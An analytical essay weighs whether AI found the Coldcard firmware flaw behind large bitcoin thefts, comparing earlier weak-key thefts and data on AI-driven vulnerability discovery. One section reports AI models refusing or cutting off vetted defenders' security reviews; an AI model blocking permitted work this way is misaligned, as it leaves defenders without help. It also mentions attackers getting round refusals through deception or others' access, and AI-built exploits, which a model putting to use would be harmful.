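Hamilton has made a related point about people. In Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin red team finds 85 critical flaws across 390 open source repos*, on a later search of other bitcoin projects, Hamilton said engineers with specialist knowledge could sometimes get high-value results from the harness. Without them, it might "smell out something is wrong" but lack the context to understand it. (The 85 flaws in that headline are unrelated to the 85 findings in the Coldcard review.)

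If a model needed an expert to point it at the boundary between two libraries, a thief who found the flaw with AI probably already knew a lot about firmware. AI would have saved that thief time, but it wouldn't have enabled a beginner to find the flaw. This complicates PYMNTS's argument that AI makes rare expertise unnecessary.

### Differences between runs

A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same code and instructions. In *I built a vulnerable app and spent $1,500*, a developer gave several models ten attempts each at an app that contained a vulnerability. GPT-5.5 succeeded seven times, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded twice, and five other models never did. Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error, and the developer put the true success rate between 40% and 89% for GPT-5.5 and between 6% and 51% for Opus 4.8.

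Suppose Coinkite ran each of the three models it tested once, and each had a 20% chance of finding the Coldcard flaw. The chance that all three would miss it is 0.8³, or about 51%. If each had a 70% chance of finding it, all three would miss it only about 3% of the time. Provided the models had the right code, Coinkite's result is therefore evidence that they don't find the flaw easily, but it does little to rule out that they find it occasionally.

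The successes have the opposite problem, because people are more likely to post a success than a failure. If 20 people each tried once with a model that had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 88%, and the failed attempts would probably go unreported. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they aren't if everyone leaves out the same library. But the example shows that Coinkite and the community testers could have honestly reported different results, even for the same model.

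### What a discovery costs

Qureshi proposes measuring the "cost of discovery", the expense of finding a vulnerability with AI. The idea is appealing for wallet makers because if an attacker can find a flaw for $2, the maker can find it first for the same amount, and would be negligent not to try. Tracking the cost over time could also let people check the vague claim that AI is making flaws easier to find.

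The cost of finding a flaw has to include the attempts that fail. In the app experiment, an attempt with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3.23 on average, but each success cost $16.15 because eight of the ten attempts found nothing. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded only three times, but at 19 cents an attempt, each success cost 62 cents, compared with $9.46 for GPT-5.5. If the $2 figure for the Coldcard flaw covers only one lucky run, the full cost of finding it is higher by an unknown amount.

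The false alarms also cost money, because someone has to check them. Semgrep's whole-file tests show how many there can be. Its published results for the five models add up as follows:

| Result of an attempt | OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD flaw | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right function as the main finding | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right function, but a different main finding | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong function or wrong kind of bug | 26 | 27 | 53 |
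| Empty answer or refusal | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All attempts | 40 | 40 | 80 |

A company that investigated the main finding of every attempt would have followed three good leads and 71 others, or about 24 others for each good one. None of the three good leads explained the flaw completely. At $2 per attempt, all 80 attempts would cost $160, or about $53 per good lead. If an engineer paid $100 an hour then needed an hour to dismiss each of the 71 others, the cost per good lead would rise to about $2,400, almost all of it for the engineer's time.

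These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to the Coldcard. Semgrep compared each answer only with the known flaw, so some of the 71 leads may have been other real bugs. Each of the two flaws it tested was inside one function, unlike the Coldcard error. The models dated from April or earlier, and those available in late July were probably better. Semgrep also sells code-scanning software, and it concluded that models do better when conventional tools first pick out suspicious code. But anyone who quotes a cheap success should still say how many wrong answers came with it. Coinkite took eight weeks to run its own review and deal with 85 findings, which did not include the flaw that mattered.

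False alarms are probably a smaller burden for thieves than for companies, which have to consider every finding that might endanger their customers. Thieves can ignore anything that doesn't lead to money. They also intend to build a working exploit, which Semgrep notes helps to separate real vulnerabilities from false ones.

Qureshi's warning therefore holds even if the $2 figure is far too low. At a thousand times that price, the discovery would have cost $2,000, and the first wave of thefts alone took about $70 million. But the figure covers only a search of the faulty wallet. A thief who didn't know which wallet was faulty would also have paid to search sound ones, and nobody has estimated that cost.

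### What a controlled test would need

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of AI models on the Coldcard firmware. Such a test would give the models the code as it stood before 30 July, including the borrowed libraries. The models would have no internet access and no training data about the thefts. Each would get the same neutral instructions and many attempts, and the testers would publish all the findings. They would also repeat the test on the corrected firmware, to see how often a model reports a faulty generator when there isn't one.

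Including older models would make the test more useful. If models from 2024 regularly found the flaw, a thief could have used AI long before 2026, so the timing of the thefts would be no reason to suspect the newest models. If only models from the summer of 2026 found it, the timing would give more reason to suspect that a thief used one of them.

So far, there is stronger evidence that AI models could exploit the flaw than that they could find it. Bitcoin Optech's report of several reproductions is good evidence that, by the end of July, frontier models could help developers turn a description of the flaw into a working attack. The community tests make it plausible that some models could also find the flaw, perhaps with help. But no public test shows a model finding it before people knew about it, and the one documented review that could have done so missed it.

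Even if a model found the flaw every time, that would not show that the thieves had used AI. Coinkite's failures do not rule out AI use either, because a model that rarely finds the flaw could still find it over many attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, a thief who made 50 attempts would have about a 92% chance of finding the flaw at least once. At $2 an attempt, this would cost $100, though the thief would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

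Faisal reports that Coinkite's postmortem fairly calls discovery by AI "a plausible hypothesis, not an attribution". The postmortem also notes that the thefts began two days after the release of Kimi K3's weights. This is a weak reason to suspect that model, which had missed the flaw in Coinkite's own test. A thief who started on the day of the release would have had about two days to find the flaw, write the search program, search the seeds and list the wallets worth emptying. The search alone could have taken that long. More machines would have shortened the search, but a thief who had found the flaw earlier would not have needed to hurry.

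## Earlier thefts from guessable keys

Thieves were emptying wallets with guessable keys long before AI models could review a large codebase. PYMNTS's *Coldcard Breach Losses Now Exceed $115 Million* (2026) quoted Twenty-One Million, a company that makes cryptocurrency trackers, which named the Wintermute theft of 2022 and the "Milk Sad" flaw of 2023 as precedents for the Coldcard thefts. The company said both came from "predictable randomness that looked identical to real randomness until someone checked".

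### Libbitcoin Explorer, 2016 to 2023

Libbitcoin Explorer is a free tool that programmers use for tasks such as making bitcoin seeds. In October 2016 its developers changed it to make seeds with a software generator that started from the computer's clock, and they released the change in March 2017. The resulting seeds had at most 32 bits of entropy, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, regardless of the length the user requested. Seeds from the older Coldcards had about 40 bits, or about 256 times as many possibilities.

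Milk Sad's *Technical write-up* is the original disclosure of the flaw in Libbitcoin Explorer. Milk Sad is a group of researchers who named themselves and the flaw after the first two words of the seed that the tool always produced when the clock read zero. The write-up's account begins on 21 July 2023, when a friend of the group found a wallet empty. The friend had made the seed on an offline laptop and kept it in Ledger and Trezor hardware wallets, which gave no more protection than the Coldcard did. A second friend had lost bitcoin in the same minute. Both had used Libbitcoin Explorer, several years apart, so group members with a security background read its code and found the cause by the end of the day.

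In the main theft, on 12 July, three transactions took about 29.65 bitcoin, worth some $850,000. Milk Sad also suspects smaller thefts from 3 May onwards, about 0.33 bitcoin in all, but no victim has reported one and an owner may have been moving their own money. The group put the total loss at over $900,000 in several currencies, which may be far too low. Reitter (2023), a member of the group, found in a follow-up, *Update #1*, that more than 1,350 ether had passed through an account linked to the main thief within a week. That would add over $2.5 million if all of it was stolen.

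Milk Sad published its findings on 8 August, about four weeks after the main theft. The Libbitcoin developers replied that they saw no bug, because nobody was supposed to use the command for real wallets. Their documentation warned that the command "can introduce cryptographic weakness", but *Mastering Bitcoin*, a well-known handbook, recommended it without such a warning. Like Coinkite, the developers had no way to contact the people who had relied on their software.

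The Libbitcoin case weakens the argument from timing, which treats five quiet years followed by sudden thefts as a sign that AI found the Coldcard flaw. The Libbitcoin flaw was in public code for more than six years before the main theft. It was also much easier to see than the Coldcard flaw, because the code openly named the unsuitable generator and a reader had to follow only one chain of function calls to reach it. The weak wallets also held money worth stealing. Reitter counted about 113 bitcoin that had moved through one small group of them since December 2016, and concluded that their owners had been lucky. A flaw can evidently lie unused for years simply because nobody who would exploit it has looked.

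News of a fault in Trust Wallet, a popular wallet program, may have prompted a thief to look for almost the same fault in Libbitcoin in 2023. Ledger Donjon found the Trust Wallet fault in November 2022 and reported it privately. The fix appeared in Trust Wallet's public code on 21 November. Thieves struck in December and again in March, taking about $170,000 in total, but Trust Wallet didn't announce the flaw until 22 April 2023. Three days later, Ledger Donjon published a write-up saying that other wallets probably had the same weakness. The first suspected Libbitcoin theft came eight days after that.

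Milk Sad says the Trust Wallet thefts "may be the prequel" to the Libbitcoin thefts. Nobody has shown that the Libbitcoin thief got the idea from them, but Reitter finds it plausible that the same thief was collecting weak wallets from both programs and perhaps others. Such a thief would have had good reason to check how a Coldcard makes its seeds.

The Libbitcoin thefts are an imperfect example of theft without AI, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before the main theft. Models of that time were poor at reviewing large codebases, but a thief could have given one a short piece of code and asked about the random number generator. The Wintermute theft happened before ChatGPT was released.

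### Profanity and the Wintermute theft, 2022

Wintermute, a firm that trades cryptocurrencies in bulk, kept funds in a vault on the Ethereum blockchain. The Block's *Experts blame a 'vanity address' bug for Wintermute's $160 million hack* reported that the address controlling the vault began with a row of zeros. A free tool called Profanity generates such "vanity" addresses by trying keys until one gives an address with the wanted characters. Wintermute's chief executive, Evgeny Gaevoy, confirmed that a flaw in Profanity led to the theft and said the firm had wanted the address to reduce transaction costs, according to Gogo (2022), in *$160M Wintermute Hack Becomes Fifth Largest DeFi Exploit of 2022*.

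Profanity began each search from one of only about 4 billion starting numbers, so its keys had the same 32-bit weakness as Libbitcoin's seeds. It isn't clear when this weakness entered the code. Gogo (2022) reported in *1inch* that the tool's developer had abandoned it a few years earlier over "fundamental security issues".

Contributors to 1inch, a cryptocurrency trading service, made the original disclosure in *A vulnerability disclosed in Profanity, an Ethereum vanity address tool*. They noticed the small starting number in early 2022, and *Wintermute Incurs $160 Million Loss from Brute Force Private Key Compromise* (2022) dates their public report on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to 17 January. But they thought that exploiting it would take thousands of graphics processors and months of work, and that the longest vanity addresses were quite safe. In June another researcher alerted them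 to suspicious activity in the wallets of several projects. They realised only a few weeks before publishing the disclosure that an attack could take far less computing power.

Nearly eight months passed between the GitHub report and the full warning, although everything needed to see the danger was public from the start. Only the idea was missing, and a good AI model might have found it sooner. The delay also shows that discovery can happen in stages. Somebody could have noticed the Coldcard's odd generator years before working out that the seeds were guessable in practice.

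1inch published its warning at 06:00 UTC on 15 September. At 20:42 the same day, a thief began taking money from Profanity addresses. The Block's *Hacker stole $3.3 million from Ethereum 'vanity addresses' created with Profanity tool* (2022) gives the loss from several of them. The Wintermute theft followed at 05:11 on 20 September, less than five days after the warning. Its value, about $160 million, was more than Galaxy's mid-August total for all the Coldcard thieves.

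There may have been earlier thefts. 1inch checked the richest vanity addresses, found that Profanity had made few of them, and concluded that thieves must have secretly emptied most of the Profanity wallets. This doesn't follow, because people with large sums may have avoided an abandoned tool. The activity in June is better evidence. If it was theft, it came after the GitHub report but before the warning that most owners could have seen.

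Wintermute may have responded in time but incompletely. A specialist quoted by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, suggested that its staff had moved the ether out of the weak address, perhaps because of 1inch's warning, but had not removed that address's control over the vault.

### Android phones and a mining pool

The oldest well-documented case is from 2013. Bitcoin apps on Android phones relied on the operating system for random numbers, but Android had not properly set up the generator, so newly created keys were weak. Signatures were also affected, because each one needs a fresh random number and reusing one can expose the wallet's key.

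Academic researchers found a version of the problem months before the public alert. In March 2013 *Randomly Failed!* (Michaelis, Meyer and Schwenk, 2013) reported significant weaknesses in the random-number code of several Java libraries, including Android's. On 11 August the bitcoin developer Mike Hearn told colleagues, in a message titled *Android key rotation*, that they had learned of severe flaws "a few days ago" (Hearn, 2013). Three days later *Some SecureRandom Thoughts* (Android Developers Blog, 2013) confirmed the cause and thanked three Korean researchers for reporting it. Google had begun investigating because of a compromised bitcoin transaction, so at least one theft probably happened before the public alert.

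The known loss was small. Nextgov's *Bitcoin robbers pocket $5,800 through Android wallet app glitch* (2013) reported at least 55 bitcoin, a figure from forum users. Bos, Halderman and colleagues searched the blockchain for repeated signature numbers and found 158 exposed keys (*Elliptic Curve Cryptography in Practice*, 2013). One address had taken over 59 bitcoin from ten of those keys between March and October 2013. That total is similar to Nextgov's but does not measure the Android loss, since their conference slides attribute only three of the repeats to Android. Other causes included a faulty web wallet, so somebody was apparently exploiting several unrelated mistakes at once, as Reitter suspects the thief of 2023 did.

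The repair was easier than Coinkite's. *Android Security Vulnerability* (2013), the public alert, listed updates for four wallet apps within two days. One of the apps, Bitcoin Wallet, moved the owner's coins to a new key automatically soon after the update. A Coldcard can't do this, because it is offline and its owner has to approve each payment.

By far the largest suspected theft of this kind went unreported for more than four years. LuBian was a mining pool, a group of bitcoin miners who share their rewards, with facilities in China and Iran. In August 2025 the blockchain-analysis company Arkham (2025) reported that in December 2020 someone appeared to have stolen 127,426 bitcoin from the pool, then worth $3.5 billion. According to DL News, the likely cause was a weak method of making keys. Milk Sad had earlier reported huge sums passing through a few weak wallets and could not rule out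 a theft in December 2020, which was probably the same event.

Neither LuBian nor any thief has acknowledged the theft, and the culprit is disputed. Miller (2025) reported in *Allegations Rise Over Theft of Bitcoin from Chinese Mining Pool* that China accused the United States of using a state-level hacking group. If a government did it, the case is weaker evidence of what ordinary criminals could do. Still, somebody apparently found and exploited guessable keys at this scale in 2020, when no AI model could have reviewed the code for them.

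### The cases side by side

For each case, the table shows the three intervals of the exploit window and when the first known theft took place. For Profanity and Trust Wallet, the time from discovery to theft starts with the friendly researchers' report, although a thief may have found the flaw separately.

| Flaw | Creation to discovery | Discovery to first theft | Disclosure to repair | First known theft |
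|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | unknown | unknown | fixed apps within days; migration unknown | probably before disclosure |
| LuBian | unknown | unknown | unknown | over 4 years before the public report |
| Profanity | unknown | about 5 months to suspected thefts, 8 to confirmed ones | tool abandoned; migration unknown | suspected before disclosure; confirmed within 15 hours after it |
| Trust Wallet | unknown | 2 to 6 weeks | code fixed 5 months before disclosure; migration unknown | 4 to 5 months before disclosure |
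| Libbitcoin Explorer | at most 6 years 9 months | unknown | unknown; developers disputed the flaw | at least 4 weeks before disclosure |
| Coldcard | at most 5 years 4 months | unknown | firmware in about a day; migration unknown | about a day before disclosure |

These thefts show that people could find weak generators, work out the keys and empty the wallets without a frontier model, so neither the type of attack nor the amount stolen is a sign of AI. The Coldcard thieves had more seeds to search than the Libbitcoin thief, but a larger search takes more computing power, which an AI model doesn't supply.

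A fast theft is not evidence of AI either, at least once a flaw is known. In April 2025, for *Oops... I Did It Again. I Reused my Nonce*, Jacquot and Donnet put a few dollars into each of a set of addresses whose keys they deliberately exposed through repeated signature numbers. On Bitcoin, thieves tried to take the money from some of the addresses in the same second that the keys became recoverable. On Ethereum it took about three hours. Simple programs that wait for a familiar mistake can do this, and such programs may have existed for years. The researchers found signs of systematic collection on Bitcoin as early as the end of 2015, though they could not prove theft. In the abstract for *Stealing Bitcoin with Math*, a 2016 talk from 2600, the speakers already lamented that "most vulnerable wallets were emptied a long time ago".

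These programs exploit only mistakes that somebody has already understood. They are comparable to the bot that was draining Coldcard wallets by 3 August and to the thieves who joined in after the advisory, but not to whoever first found the flaw.

The earlier thefts show that people could find weak random number generators without AI, but not that they would find one as well hidden as Coldcard's. A reader of Libbitcoin's or Profanity's code could see the weak starting value in the program itself, while the Coldcard error was visible only when code from three projects was read together. A thief in 2026 could also have used an AI model for work that earlier thieves did by hand.

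The table can't show whether exploit windows are getting shorter. Only two rows give a time from creation to discovery, and both times are upper limits. The Coldcard's limit is 17 months lower than Libbitcoin's, but either thief may have known of the flaw for years. The times from discovery to theft come from just two cases, both in 2022. The shortest gap between a disclosure and a confirmed theft, under 15 hours, is also from 2022.

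The list is incomplete as well, because these cases became public only when a victim complained or a researcher searched for them. In July 2025, two years after the original disclosure, Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025) announced more than 224,000 newly found weak wallets, a cluster 85 times bigger than previously known. If this table had been drawn up that month, it would have left out LuBian, its largest loss.

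## What wider measurements say about AI and the exploit window

PYMNTS's claim is about software in general, so counts covering tens of thousands of flaws can test it better than six thefts. Most of these counts come from companies that sell security products or AI models, and each covers only part of the exploit window.

### The Bitcoin Red Team

Within days of the Coldcard thefts, volunteers began using AI models to look for other flaws in bitcoin's open-source software. They called themselves the Bitcoin Red Team, after the usual name for people who attack a system to test it. Their leaders were Rob Hamilton, who had reviewed the Coldcard firmware with AI that spring, and calle, the pseudonymous developer of a digital-cash system called Cashu.

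Bitcoin Magazine reported that after 27.5 hours the team had 4,962 findings in 390 projects and had rated 85 findings critical and 635 high. It had spent over $40,000 on AI models, which the OpenSats fund covered. In *Bitcoin Red Team Update*, calle reported that 25 developers had scanned 501 projects after 108 hours and had 7,958 findings, 1,280 of them high or critical. The AI bill had passed $58,000, or about $7 per finding.

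The team had rated the "85 critical flaws" in the headlines as critical but had not confirmed all of them. Its harness tries to reproduce each suspected flaw, and by the second count 24.7% of the findings had a proof of concept, a demonstration that others can repeat. That is nearly 2,000 findings, at about $30 each, out of roughly 8,000. A proof of concept shows that a flaw is real, but a thief may still have no way to make money from it.

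The second check came from the projects' maintainers, who confirmed many of the serious reports, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*, which gives no number. calle also took the growing share of high and critical ratings as a sign of better accuracy, but that share would also grow if the models exaggerated severity more. The growing share of findings with a proof of concept is better evidence of accuracy.

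The team produced findings faster than it and the projects' maintainers could handle them. By the second count it had reported only 29.4% of its findings to the projects concerned. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported that calle had apologised to maintainers overwhelmed by the reports and said the team was still learning to tell real findings from noise. calle defended the speed, saying others could find the same bugs. Hamilton said the bottleneck was now coordination rather than discovery.

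The sweep is good evidence for PYMNTS's argument that searching for flaws now takes little effort. Two dozen people could hardly have read 501 projects in four and a half days without AI. The sweep provides little evidence of how long the flaws had existed, because the team didn't publish their ages. It also doesn't show that the team would have caught a flaw like Coldcard's. The pace of findings is consistent with calle's statement that the team had mostly used up the "low-hanging fruit". The team logged about 26 serious findings an hour up to the first count and about 7 an hour after it, although stricter ratings may explain some of the drop.

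### Models that refused to help

The team did most of this work with Chinese models. Kimi K3 accounted for 74% of the spending, partly because American models kept refusing. Hamilton had passed the identity checks for OpenAI's programme for trusted security researchers, but OpenAI's system still blocked further analysis of a codebase whose flaws Hamilton had already reported to its developers. Days later Hamilton got access to a special OpenAI security model, which cut the work off within 19 minutes.

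Francis Pouliot, founder of the exchange Bull Bitcoin, said a Chinese model found a way to steal money from a project, demonstrated it on a private test network and helped fix it. The American models he paid for would not review the fix. On 10 August the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, published an open letter from more than 70 organisations asking AI companies to give defenders dependable access.

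These accounts are about access and don't show that the Chinese models were better at finding flaws. By 8 August the team was also using security models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and calle called the results "incredible". American models also refuse to help a thief, unless the thief uses deception or someone else's access, so the letter's claim that sophisticated attackers face no such limits is too simple. But a thief can download Kimi K3 as easily as Hamilton can, so refusals take away an advantage that defenders might have had. That could matter a great deal in a race to find a flaw first.

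### How well AI judges what it finds

Someone who receives thousands of findings has to decide which to look at first, and the AI's own ratings are a poor guide. zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic code, pointed AI agents at a library by Bron Labs. The library is for threshold signatures, in which several parties hold shares of a key and sign together, so that nobody ever has the whole key. Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 took turns as auditor and checker. They produced 30 findings, and zkSecurity's staff validated and wrote up four:

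| Bug | AI's rating | Bron Labs' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Key shares stored wrongly | critical | high |
| Hash function forgets earlier input | high | low |
| Check on curve points gives the opposite answer | high | medium |
| Test for zero tests for one | low | low |

In the worst of these, a programmer had swapped the two parts into which each party splits its secret share. The library should store three times the first part plus the second, so with parts of 5 and 4 it would store 17 instead of 19. The parties could then be unable to produce a valid signature, which would lock up their money without giving it to anyone.

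The models overrated the danger of three of the four faults. According to zkSecurity, the danger of a fault in a library depends on the programs that use it, and the models rate for the worst case because they don't have access to those programs. Bron Labs' own protocols, for example, didn't use the faulty hash function or the faulty curve check.

Missing context could also lead a model to underrate a bug. A model that saw only MicroPython's code would have had no reason to rate its software random number generator as dangerous. Four bugs are too few to tell how often either mistake happens.

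zkSecurity also found that repeated runs with the same model and similar instructions turned up roughly the same bugs. This lowers the odds of a thief finding the Coldcard flaw by trying again and again, because if a model tends to miss the same things every time, the later attempts add little. A better harness helps more, according to zkSecurity, which sells one.

If runs converge, a thief and an honest researcher with the same model will tend to find the same flaws. zkSecurity suspects this happened at Bron Labs, whose developers fixed the other 26 findings before zkSecurity could validate them. An earlier, similar zkSecurity audit of CIRCL, a cryptographic library from the internet company Cloudflare, found seven bugs worth reporting, and people again checked each one before disclosure.

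### Twice as many recorded flaws

Most publicly disclosed flaws get a number in a shared catalogue called CVE, so the catalogue's size is a rough measure of how many flaws are being found. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU counted 97,664 as of the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In September, experts were still projecting 96,000 for the full year.

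Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed "a majority of what we're seeing" to searches with AI. This is his expert judgement, since most entries don't record how somebody found the flaw. Only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the total, were credited to Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing gives companies its Mythos model to search their own software.

The count leaves out flaws that the finder kept secret, which are the ones a thief would use. It also doesn't measure the interval from a flaw's creation to its discovery, because the catalogue records when a flaw became public, not when it was introduced. AI might at first lengthen the average interval, because a model that searches old code finds flaws that have been there for five or ten years. The average would fall only later, once the old flaws had gone and most discoveries were in recent code. Coldcard's 64-month interval would be consistent with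 that initial rise whether or not AI was used to find the flaw.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) has the most detailed figures on timing. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, which, taken alone, supports PYMNTS's account.

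Other figures from the same data suggest otherwise. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024 (presumably also for half-years). That is only slightly more, even though far more new flaws were available. The median can also fall without any flaw being attacked sooner, because it covers every flaw added to the list in the period, including 55 that attackers first used more than four years after publication. If fewer such old flaws are added in a half-year, the median drops.

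In 2025, 28.93% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list were attacked on or before the day they were published. In the first half of 2026, the share fell to 23.43%. The number of such flaws probably fell too, since the list grew only 10% faster than in the previous half-year. The Coldcard flaw belongs to this group, which should have grown if AI were mainly helping attackers find flaws before anyone else.

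VulnCheck can count only attacks that somebody noticed, so a careful thief who emptied a few wallets a year would not be on its list. Its figures also stop in June, before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

### Is exploitation growing?

VulnCheck's figure of 1.4% is the number of flaws newly found to be under attack in a period divided by the number newly published in that period. News reports often repeat it as the share of flaws that attackers exploit, but the two groups only partly overlap. Of the 495 exploited flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year before the first known attack, so they can't have been published in 2026. Without them the ratio is below 1%. But many of the flaws published this year may still turn out to be exploited, because evidence of exploitation often takes months or years to appear.

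Even if attackers use a steady 1.4% of flaws, they use twice as many when the number of flaws doubles. In November, Cornelißen described the 1.4% as stable. If it applied to all 100,222 entries, attackers would have started using about 1,400 flaws, some 900 of them since the end of June, a steep rise from 495 in the first half. If the November figure just repeated the ratio for the first half, it doesn't cover the autumn.

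Google's figures run two months longer and show faster growth. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports Google's count of 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which raises the monthly rate by about two-thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth at almost 100%, which must come from a different comparison.

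The security company Rapid7 (2026) found almost no growth in the second quarter, although its count of serious new flaws had doubled in a year. The three companies differ in which flaws they count and over what period:

| Source | Period | New flaws | Flaws newly under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | first half of 2026, against the previous half-year | up 45% | up 10%, to 495 |
| Google | January to August 2026 | monthly number doubled, to 10,740 | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |
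| Rapid7 | second quarter of 2026, against a year earlier | serious flaws doubled, to 8,539 | roughly steady, at 40 |

In VulnCheck's and Rapid7's figures, discovery grew much faster than exploitation. Google's exploitation figure also grew quickly. Because it covers July and August, it may include the start of a rise that came too late for the other two counts. The growth could also reflect which flaws Google chooses to track. None of the three counts measures whether the attackers used AI.

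VulnCheck looked at 1,061 flaws that honest researchers had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same ratio as for flaws in general. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation. The figure isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a flaw is listed as an AI discovery when its finder asks for credit, and a thief who found one with AI would have kept quiet.

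### Attackers who used AI

There is one well-documented case of criminals apparently using AI to find a software flaw before the software's makers knew of it. In May 2026 Google announced, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix is available. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the exploit got around two-factor login in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, and that a criminal group had planned to use it on a large scale.

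Google had the criminals' program, but nobody outside the investigation has the equivalent for the Coldcard thefts. The program contained an invented severity score and was formatted as tidily as a textbook, both typical of a language model. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find the flaw as well as to exploit it. The evidence is better for the exploit, because the style of a program shows who or what wrote it, and a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. The group's mistakes had probably spoiled the attack, and Google told the tool's makers about the flaw.

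This case makes it more plausible that a thief could have found the Coldcard flaw with AI in the summer of 2026, but it is only one case. An earlier review by Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so they were common before anyone had caught a criminal making one with AI. Google attributed the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into working attacks, rather than to many new zero-days.

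Much of this speed comes after disclosure. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare versions of a program from before and after a fix, work out what the flaw was, and attack people who have not updated. Their example is a flaw that an AI research agent found on its own in software by the security company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. But Google only calls it possible that such attackers work with AI, and four days is not unusually fast, since in 2022 a thief was emptying Profanity wallets less than 15 hours after the public warning.

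The amount of attack code in public is a poor measure of how much AI helps. Peterson (2026) wrote in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. AI accounts for much of the growth, but fake exploits were common, and VulnCheck most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit.

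Models' results in hacking tests have changed much faster than the counts of real attacks. CoinShares cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models attacked a simulated company network in 32 stages. GPT-4o completed 1.7 stages on average in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026 with the same computing budget. By December, the institute had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one.

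That test bears mostly on the interval from discovery to first attack, although the models also had to find weaknesses that nobody had planted. No defenders were trying to stop the models. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake had given the models extra access at the start. Both models came out after the Coldcard thefts in July, so the result is more relevant to future thefts than to those.

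In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to restricted ones. According to the centre, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. This is the clearest official support for the idea that AI is speeding up attacks. However, the reported findings don't cover how soon the attacks came after discovery or disclosure, and attacks that ordinary precautions can stop have little in common with one that exploits a flaw 15 reviews had missed.

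The bitcoin exchange service Boltz suspended its service in early August after what it described as a surge of automated, AI-assisted probing and several contained exploits. HRF (2026), the newsletter of the Human Rights Foundation, listed four other services that had to suspend features because they relied on Boltz. Boltz's customers kept their money. The newsletter doesn't explain how Boltz recognised the probing as AI-assisted.

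### Repair is slower than discovery

Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws that its models find in open-source software. They show how far repair can fall behind:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported and not yet repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

From May to November, Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for every one that maintainers repaired, and the backlog of unrepaired flaws roughly tripled. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays the number of flaws reported by May, and *Project Glasswing* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) gives the figure of 97 repairs. The November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

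Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings before the November count, so the true number of new reports may differ. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight from Anthropic to the maintainers and may include false alarms, which need no repair. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those, a much higher rate than the Bitcoin Red Team could show. Maintainers had also had little time to repair the flaws in recent reports.

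The security writer Bruce Schneier found "something fishy" in Anthropic's first figures and objected that the company was asking the public to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck reviewed the ledger after five months and called AI tools valuable for finding flaws, but wrote that Anthropic's figures "just don't reconcile". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported. Maintainers had repaired only about 4% of the reported flaws by that count, and about 12% by Anthropic's.

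VulnCheck also noticed that fixes for several flaws in the ledger seem to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaws. The maintainers or another researcher may have found them first. This fits zkSecurity's impression that people with similar models keep finding the same bugs. A thief with a similar model might therefore also find any of the unfixed flaws in the backlog.

Some developers do fix flaws quickly. Bron Labs, which had a single library and a team actively working on it, fixed its bugs promptly. In its first progress report on the project, Anthropic said that large companies were speeding up too. A Palo Alto Networks release had contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Volunteers with a neglected project can't do the same, and calle advised people to assume that unmaintained bitcoin software is broken.

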